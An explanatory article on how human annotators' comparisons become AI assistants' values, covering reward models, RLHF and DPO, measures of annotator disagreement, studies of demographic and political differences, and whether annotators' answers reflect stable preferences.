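# Annotator disagreement and group polarisation in the human feedback that shapes AI values

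## How do annotators' judgements become an assistant's values?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company first trains the model on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. The model can then imitate almost any kind of writing, including the rude, false and dangerous kinds, so the company trains it again. This second round, called post-training, uses people's judgements about which answers are better. Annotators make these judgements by comparing, rating or labelling the model's answers, usually for pay. The company then turns the record of their choices, known as preference data, into a training signal.

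Annotators' judgements are uncontroversial on many questions. Nearly everyone prefers a recipe that works to one that doesn't, for example. But people also ask assistants about abortion, immigration and God, and annotators disagree on those subjects much as everyone else does. Training still has to favour one judgement or some mixture of them, and the assistant will then repeat the result to millions of people. This raises two worries that people often confuse. One is that the annotators are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. The other is that something in the process, whether discussion among annotators or the calculations used in training, pushes their views towards an extreme.

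### One question about assisted dying

Suppose a user asks whether the law should let terminally ill adults end their lives with a doctor's help. The model drafts two answers. Answer A sets out the main arguments on each side without taking one. Answer B argues that a dying adult's own choice should settle the matter. An annotator then clicks on the one they think is better.

The click doesn't show why the annotator chose A. They may oppose assisted dying, dislike being lectured by software, or just think A had better paragraphs.

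Suppose 100 annotators see this pair and 70 choose A (an invented figure). The developer now needs a way to judge answers that no annotator has ever compared, and for that it trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe before proposing their own alternative to it. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model:

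P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the user's prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The score of answer A is r(x, A), exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores predict an even split among annotators, and a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, predicts a 70–30 split. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer about assisted dying would leave them unchanged.

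The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer an annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. This means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

The 0.85 doesn't distinguish a divided group from an undecided one. It is the same whether seventy people would always pick A and thirty would always pick B, or a hundred people would each pick A seven times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to AI training, spells out the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noisy readings of a single truth. That assumption is reasonable for recipes but strange for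 assisted dying.

Next the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well. In symbols, it looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the model from which training began, and E is the average over the training prompts and over the assistant's own answers to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the assistant's answers. It equals zero when the assistant behaves just as it did at the start, and it grows as the two part ways. The number β sets the price of parting. A large β holds the assistant close to the starting model; a small one lets the reward model's scores dominate.

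In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats without annotators taking part. The KL penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on answers somewhat like those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues also credit the penalty with keeping the assistant's answers varied. However, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proved that when the penalty's weight, β, is at its usual setting of between 0.01 and 0.1, the RLHF objective makes majority-preferred answers far more common than their support among annotators.

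Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the alternative that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, aims at the same objective by a shorter route. The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it is expensive. But turn the equation round and the score becomes r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and what remains is a quantity to minimise that contains nothing except the probabilities of the assistant and its starting model:

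−E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

The average is over the recorded comparisons. The annotator's choice of A now directly raises the assistant's probability of A relative to B, and does so more strongly if the assistant currently ranks B above A. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty remains implicitly, through π₀. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF has the assistant write new answers to be scored. To see what the annotators' values turned into, a researcher can query the reward model in RLHF, but under DPO has to work out the implied scores from the assistant itself. Like RLHF, DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model of the annotators.

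If a user words the question differently, or asks for a speech in favour of assisted dying, the finished assistant's response depends on how its training generalises. Halpern and colleagues count three generalisations: from the answers annotators compared to answers nobody has seen, from the developer's prompts to users' prompts, and from the hired annotators to everyone else. An annotator's judgement about assisted dying could affect replies about abortion law. Developers can't tell from the preference data alone whether it has, so they test the trained assistant.

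Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, runs one such test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Another Claude model grades the replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated the two sides with similar depth and quality in 97.9% of cases when developers accessed it directly and in 99.0% on claude.ai. It acknowledged other points of view in only 41.4% of cases with direct access and 60.2% on claude.ai, where it has standing instructions to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. So some of what users take for the assistant's values probably comes from a few lines of text that the company adds after training. The test also has a limit that matters for assisted dying, because an assistant could treat two sides equally and pass even if its idea of which two sides exist came from a very unusual group of people.

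### Where people's judgements enter in 2026

Comparing answers is only one of the ways annotators' judgements reach an assistant. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the technical report that accompanies a release), Anthropic lists three jobs for crowd workers, whom it engages through outside platforms: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In preference selection, workers choose which of two answers they prefer. Safety raters instead judge whether an answer is dangerous, and might mark one that gives practical detail about lethal drugs as dangerous whatever they think the law should be.

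Written guidelines also shape an assistant's values. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. According to Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, it plays a crucial role in training and has final authority over all other guidance, including more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice. On political and social topics, it asks Claude by default to provide balanced information, represent several perspectives where moral consensus is lacking, and not volunteer political opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults. In the assisted-dying example, the defaults favour answer A. Anthropic wrote them down, with contributions from people outside the company and from several Claude models, before any annotator saw the pair of answers.

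AI feedback gives such documents a larger role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper from the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, describes the main variants. In the basic version, a language model does the ranking in place of annotators, which costs much less and, in early studies, works about as well. In Constitutional AI, the ranking model applies principles that the developer wrote. Collective Constitutional AI lets an outside body choose the principles, for example one selected because it is representative, and Inverse Constitutional AI uses a model to extract principles from annotators' past choices. All of these still depend on human judgement, but it enters earlier, through the wording of the principles and the text from which the ranking model learned what words like "harmful" mean.

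Developers publish much more about the documents than about the annotators. Anyone can read the constitution and find out who wrote it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure. The average score was about 40, and training data was among the topics on which companies revealed least. Three of the questions concern the people who make the data. They cover the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions those people receive, and their pay, location and protections.

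Anthropic scored zero on all three in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the detailed scoring of its Claude 4 models. The company confirmed that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, and called the rest proprietary. The scorers gave no credit for the annotator instructions in Anthropic's older research because it was unclear whether the company still used them. Anthropic also withheld the sources and purposes of its synthetic data, a disclosure that would presumably have covered AI feedback.

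OpenAI must also have scored zero on the same three questions, because Wan and colleagues found only two on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic didn't, and those were about bug bounties and data retention. The scores date from December 2025. The September 2026 system card has two sentences on crowd workers, which cover pay and working conditions in general terms but don't give a headcount, a location or any instructions. A user who wonders why Claude won't take sides on assisted dying can look up what Anthropic wants, but not who judged the responses.

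### What are the annotators for?

Coyne's paper offers three accounts of the annotators' role. Depending on the account, the 30 who preferred B made a mistake, supplied a data point or lost a vote.

On the first account, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, the 2022 project in which OpenAI fine-tuned its models with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and when hiring annotators, they used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels. If this is the annotators' job, either the 30 or the 70 guessed wrong about what the company wanted. The designers can overrule all 100, because the only standard is what the designers would have said.

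The second account treats annotators as sources of evidence, and its implications depend on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether an answer states Oregon's assisted-dying law correctly, the 30 in the minority count as error. Adding annotators helps because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as their number grows. If the annotators are instead evidence of what a community thinks, the 70–30 split is the finding, and a developer who keeps only the majority verdict discards it. Testing annotators for agreement with one another makes sense only in the first case. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF under this account because the company let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

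Annotators might also have authority because of who they are, as a randomly chosen jury does, whether or not they have detected anything. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". On this view, the 30 have lost a vote. Majority rule is the usual way to settle a vote, but it needs a defence, especially if the same 30 lose every time. Coyne sets two conditions for this authority. The annotators must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by their judgements. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that hired them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and companies could do the same. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but nothing Anthropic has disclosed about its crowd workers shows that either condition is met.

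Coyne recommends the authority account for political controversies. Assisted dying looks like a good candidate because reasonable people keep disagreeing about it and no agreed standard settles the matter. Someone who believes there is a moral fact about assisted dying could still want to use annotators' judgements as evidence of it, but they would need a way to tell which annotators are good at detecting moral facts. Coyne grants that the extension account has an advantage too. It leaves responsibility with the developer, while a company that defers to a panel can blame the panel. Worse, a company could screen annotators for agreement with its own staff and then present the result as the public's view, a kind of mismatch Coyne calls misattribution.

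InstructGPT's instructions told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whose standards to use. One annotator may apply company policy, another their own conscience, and a third their guess at what their neighbours think. Coyne suspects that this explains part of the low agreement that researchers often report. No experiment has tested this conjecture yet, but if it's right, some of the 70–30 split reflects different understandings of the task rather than different views about dying.

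### Polarisation, dispersion and drift

"Polarisation" has at least two meanings, and a group can easily polarise in one sense but not the other. Group polarisation is the movement of a group's average view, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. For example, five annotators might rate their support for answer B at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, an average of 2. After talking it over, they rate it again at 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The average has risen to 3.4, so the group has polarised. But their dispersion, the spread of views within the group, has fallen from a range of four points to a range of one.

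Political polarisation occurs when a society's camps move apart in opinion or come to dislike one another. It requires at least two camps, whereas group polarisation requires only one group. Group polarisation can widen the gap between camps. If five opponents of B start at the mirror-image ratings and hold their own discussion with the mirror-image result, the distance between the two averages grows from 4 points to 6.8, while the members of each group feel more in harmony than before. Experiments on discussion among like-minded people find such shifts. But the pipeline above doesn't require annotators to discuss anything. Software can pool a hundred separate clicks into a lopsided assistant, which may be bad but isn't group polarisation, because no annotator has to change their mind.

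The broader term "drift" covers both possibilities. It means a systematic gap between the values in the data or the assistant and those of a stated reference population. The population has to be stated because the same assistant can drift from one population and match another. On Coyne's extension account, the reference population is the company's own designers, so an assistant that shares their views on assisted dying has not drifted, even if its views are far from the public's.

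Drift has four possible sources: selection, social influence, pooling and optimisation. Suppose the reference population is the adults of one country, and 60% of them would prefer answer A. Selection causes drift if the developer recruits annotators of whom 70% prefer A. Social influence from a chat room, a colleague or an AI-written suggestion may then raise the figure to 80%. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers pool conflicting judgements by keeping only the majority's choice before training, which would discard the judgements of the remaining 20%. Optimisation can then turn a modest advantage in score into an assistant that gives answer A almost every time. These errors can also offset each other. If recruitment had favoured supporters of B and the chat room had then pushed them towards A, the pool could have returned to 60%, and a check of the preference data against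 the public would have found nothing wrong.

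## How often do annotators disagree, and what about?

The 70–30 split over assisted dying was a made-up example, and researchers can rarely measure such splits in real preference data. As Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public datasets either have one annotator per comparison or merge several people's judgements into one label. Where researchers have kept several judgements of the same pair of answers, annotators disagree on between a quarter and a half of pairs, depending on how the researchers count disagreement.

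### Percentages and coefficients

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hadn't screened and whose judgements it didn't use for training, agreed about 77% of the time. That year, Anthropic found that its researchers and crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons in its helpfulness and harmlessness project.

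These figures sound better than they are, because two people who click at random on one of two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction when there are two annotators, subtracts that luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and Anthropic's 63% gives 0.26.

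Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha can handle many annotators who each rated different sets of items, and on a rating scale it can treat small differences as less serious than large ones. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Cisco researchers Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend coefficients like these over raw percentages of agreement.

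Percentage agreement and kappa can differ greatly. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use what they remember about a user's preferences, had two annotators check its test materials. On whether a stored preference applied to a situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. On another check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. Almost everything passed that second check, so two people passing items at random in the same proportions would have agreed 97.77% of the time. The annotators agreed that nearly everything passed, but not on which items failed. Kappa matters more if those failures are dangerous answers, while the percentage is more useful to a developer who only wants to know how many labels would change with a different annotator.

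The number of options also affects how often annotators agree. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from random choice. Pairs of annotators agreed about 57% of the time, a respectable result given that chance agreement would be 25%.

The most informative public datasets are MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which contain answers to requests that come mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs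 in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The kappas, weighted so that large disagreements count for more, were 0.268 and 0.389 respectively.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a later analysis of MultiPref, found a higher rate of disagreement. Two of the four annotators on each pair were screened experts and two were ordinary crowd workers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. This is higher than 39% partly because it also counts pairs where one expert preferred a response and the other chose a tie. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably people being inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days picked the same side only 68% of the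 time.

### Mostly length, format and unclear requests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also read diverging pairs by hand and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
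| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

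Length is the biggest single cause of disagreement. One annotator prefers a 350-word answer about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and another prefers a 50-word answer. The table has no category for politics or morality. The closest is disputes over refusals, as when a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one answer lists some while the other says there aren't any. If every dispute about refusals concerned values, except those about what the model is capable of, and the categories never overlapped, values would explain at most 41% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2.

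These shares are rough. They come from small samples, and when three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. The error row covers mistakes in the answers, which one annotator may notice and another miss, but the taxonomy has no category for an annotator who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues take the study to show that annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements. I think that's too generous, because two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason behind a careless click will usually find one.

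The answers annotators are shown also limit what they can disagree about. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes two secular replies, a religious annotator can only choose between them on length or tone. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Meta, drew sets of four answers to everyday requests from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values such as religion, family and deference to authority. When the researchers told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. So the taxonomy probably understates how much annotators' values differ, because annotators get few chances to show it in ordinary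 preference data.

### Countries, demographic groups and politics

Three projects set out to record who disagrees with whom. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey and then talked with 21 language models. Some conversations were about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a subject that divides their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

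In the survey, most participants thought it important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. In the conversations, participants' favourite models varied with where they lived and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But the order of the leading models also changed between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. No model was the top choice of a majority, and the most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared among the opening replies. Length, formatting and refusals explained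 only 6% of the variation in scores.

PRISM has two drawbacks. Its participants all spoke English and leaned White, Western and educated, and each conversation had only one participant, so, as Jha notes, no two people rated the same item and nobody can calculate an agreement rate. Kirk and colleagues did find groups of people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists, but preferences still differed within these groups.

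DICES has far fewer conversations than PRISM but far more raters for each one. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections. The more balanced one has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 Americans across age and ethnic groups, had each one judge all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, and then dropped 19 raters for poor work. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. Agreement was low, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24. The crowd's majority verdict differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations, and in most of those cases the experts saw a danger that the crowd didn't.

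Latine raters agreed most among themselves on a chance-corrected coefficient, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Group membership was a weak predictor of individual DICES ratings, although age was a strong one in a separate dataset on toxic comments. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked ethnicity to polarised labels in all but one of the datasets it covered. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, but ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender or how harmful the conversation was. These results suggest that groups differ on average, but that knowing a rater's group does little to predict how they'll rate a given conversation.

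The third project is Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built using more varied answers. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

For a separate survey by the same team, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. Each participant chose among four answers to 20 everyday requests. The researchers had a language model write the answers and prompted it to make some lean towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Participants within each country differed a lot, but overall choices were similar across countries. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the requests were about things like travel and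 wedding toasts, whereas the international surveys that show large differences between countries include questions about God and abortion.

The spread within countries also needs some discounting. One of the four answers was the model's default reply, and the main analysis excluded every case where a participant chose it. Americans chose it 61% of the time, which left the average American with only about five scored choices across both kinds of values. Scores based on so few choices would vary between people by chance alone.

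There is less evidence about politics because PRISM's survey and DICES both left out political affiliation. The best clues come from studies in which people labelled social media posts. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), party affiliation affected how annotators classified the subject of comments about COVID-19 vaccines, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted being vaccinated. Even on the subject question, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as well as annotators did overall, with a kappa of 0.51. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators' ideology was moderately associated with whether they labelled a post as speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their party had almost no association with whether they labelled it a conspiracy theory (0.07). Democrats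 and Republicans might disagree more when choosing between two AI answers about abortion than they did on any of these tasks.

### Hate speech and "hidden consensus"

Two studies from 2026 look for value differences in annotators' disagreements. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reanalyses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. They may be right, but in the other 57% of disputed test posts at least one worker thought the post was normal, so most disputes were about whether anything was wrong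 with the post at all.

HateXplain's workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Workers who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as workers who chose the same label (0.586 against 0.568, where 1 means identical highlighting). If careless reading had caused the disagreement, they should have highlighted different words, so this is decent evidence that they had read the posts. The evidence is weaker for short posts with one slur, which leave little else to highlight, and the workers may still have understood the definitions of "hateful" and "offensive" differently. Classifiers trained on the majority labels did far worse on disputed posts than on unanimous ones.

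*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a prompt can have several acceptable answers. For example, Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if you mean the Federation of Malaya and from 1963 if you mean the formation of Malaysia. The researchers gave 20 Malaysian participants prompts based on local online discussions, with three AI-written answers to each. Three participants judged whether each answer was acceptable. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority approved at least two answers. Picking a single winner would discard the other approved answers, which the researchers call hidden consensus.

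The 79% figure can't show that the approvals reflect distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The case for distinct cultural perspectives therefore rests on participants' written reasons. People can also find two answers acceptable and still clearly prefer one. And a reward model scores every answer, so it doesn't discard a close runner-up as picking a single winner does. The study does show that a forced choice hides whether the losing answer was bad or just slightly less good.

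### Can three labels tell a value from a mistake?

Split labels alone don't show whether annotators disagree or one of them made a mistake. Suppose everyone agrees that certain posts are hateful, but each annotator mislabels one in ten by mistake. Three annotators will then split on 27% of the posts (3 × 0.1 × 0.9). If nobody makes mistakes but one person in ten sincerely believes these posts are only offensive, three annotators chosen at random will also split on 27%. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that their own study has this problem, since it collected three labels per post and a two-to-one split could just mean that one person misread the post.

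A hundred annotators would show more precisely that opinion divides 90–10, but not why. To find out, researchers need to know whether the same people dissent in the same direction on similar items, or give the same answer when asked again. DICES allows the first check because every rater judged every conversation, but Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere beliefs from error still needs more work.

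Another approach is to improve the instructions and see which disagreements disappear. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies, since confusion about the task should fade once the task is clearer. They also warn against pushing too hard for agreement. They retell the story of UCLA researchers who did so in a study of television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, a developer could get 100 annotators to agree about assisted dying by telling them always to prefer the neutral answer, but this wouldn't change the views of the 30 who liked answer B.

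## Do annotators' answers record stable preferences?

Suppose the 30 annotators who chose answer B judge the same two answers again a week later. If 28 of them choose B again, they probably hold a view about assisted dying, or at least about how an assistant should discuss it. If only 15 do, the developer may have trained a reward model partly on random choices. Developers can seldom tell which is the case, because they rarely ask the same person to judge the same answers twice.

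Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that this question comes before any debate about how to combine annotators' preferences, because some clicks may not express a preference.

### No view, a new view, or a different question

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions varied over time as if at random. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who has never thought about assisted dying still has to choose A or B, and nobody can learn anything about their values from that choice. Asking again can expose such answers, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some comparisons twice.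 The remedy is to drop these answers or give them less weight, and to offer an "unsure" button.

Other people form their preferences when they are asked, which the psychologist Paul Slovic called the construction of preference. People will choose one option over another and then assign a higher value to the one they rejected, and they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". An annotator might prefer B after reading a question that mentions a patient's pain, and A after one that mentions pressure on disabled people. Both considerations matter to them, so discarding their answers would waste information. It makes more sense to improve the question, for example by trying several wordings or asking about accuracy and balance separately.

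Annotators can also have firm preferences but interpret the same question differently. When told to pick the more helpful answer, one looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something they can act on. Asking again won't reveal this, because each of them will repeat the same choice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale never changed their rating by more than one point when they saw a pair again. But they agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. They may have had different ideas of what "similar" means. The developer can fix this by defining the word or interviewing annotators about how they use it.

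None of these remedies suits a real conflict of values. If the 30 understood the task, had thought about assisted dying and would choose B again, dropping them would remove a legitimate view, and a clearer question would not resolve the disagreement. The developer would then have to decide how much say the minority should get. If their answers were non-attitudes, there would be no minority view to weigh, and personalising an assistant to those answers would only fit it to random clicks.

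### Similar prompts, different scores

To find out how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts range from benign to plainly harmful, and most are borderline.

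Ghafouri and colleagues used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and measure how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match. They counted two prompts as similar if the match was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

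These rates overstate the problem. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. An annotator who rated the second more than 15 points higher was counted as inconsistent, despite agreeing with the researchers' own judgement. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are of this kind.

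The other three pairs are a fairer test because the two prompts in each pair ask for the same thing in different words. Annotators scored the two prompts more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a very similar request about its boron levels. Gaps of more than 30 points were much more common on the two technical pairs (22% and 24%) than on a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%), so some annotators may not have understood what they were rating. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In a follow-up survey of only 15 people, two (about 13%) changed their score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

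PRISM has a similar problem. About half of its 136 flagged pairs involved different answers from the AI, which people are supposed to score differently. An appendix gives a second count at the same threshold, in which 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. PRISM participants had only about six conversations each, so most of these pairs are probably competing answers to the same message. The median annotator's figure of 56.4% is close to this 55% and probably has the same flaw.

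### The 44 repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the flagged PRISM pairs in which the same model had given the same answer to the same prompt. That left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They read each one and judged what had gone wrong.

| Label | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
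| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that just repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

We can't use the 44 cases to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being contradictory. The labels also follow almost automatically from the subject. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they labelled every inconsistent score for a greeting a non-attitude. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four got that label, even though Converse first found non-attitudes in answers to political questions.

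Some of the gaps may come from PRISM's design. Participants scored answers side by side, so a plain greeting could get 100 next to a bad answer and 50 next to a better one. After the first exchange, they saw two answers from the same model, which could be identical. That would explain how one person gave both 100 and 50 to the same reply about investment tips. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50. That score is hard to hit by hand on a slider that doesn't show its numbers, so perhaps nobody moved those sliders. Kirk and colleagues warned that the slider would add some noise to each person's scores.

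### Are inconsistent annotators more permissive?

The paper's boldest claim is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

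Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios. The researchers conclude that unstable annotators, those with high ratios, are more permissive. Demographics, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't avoid high-ratio annotators by recruiting on those traits.

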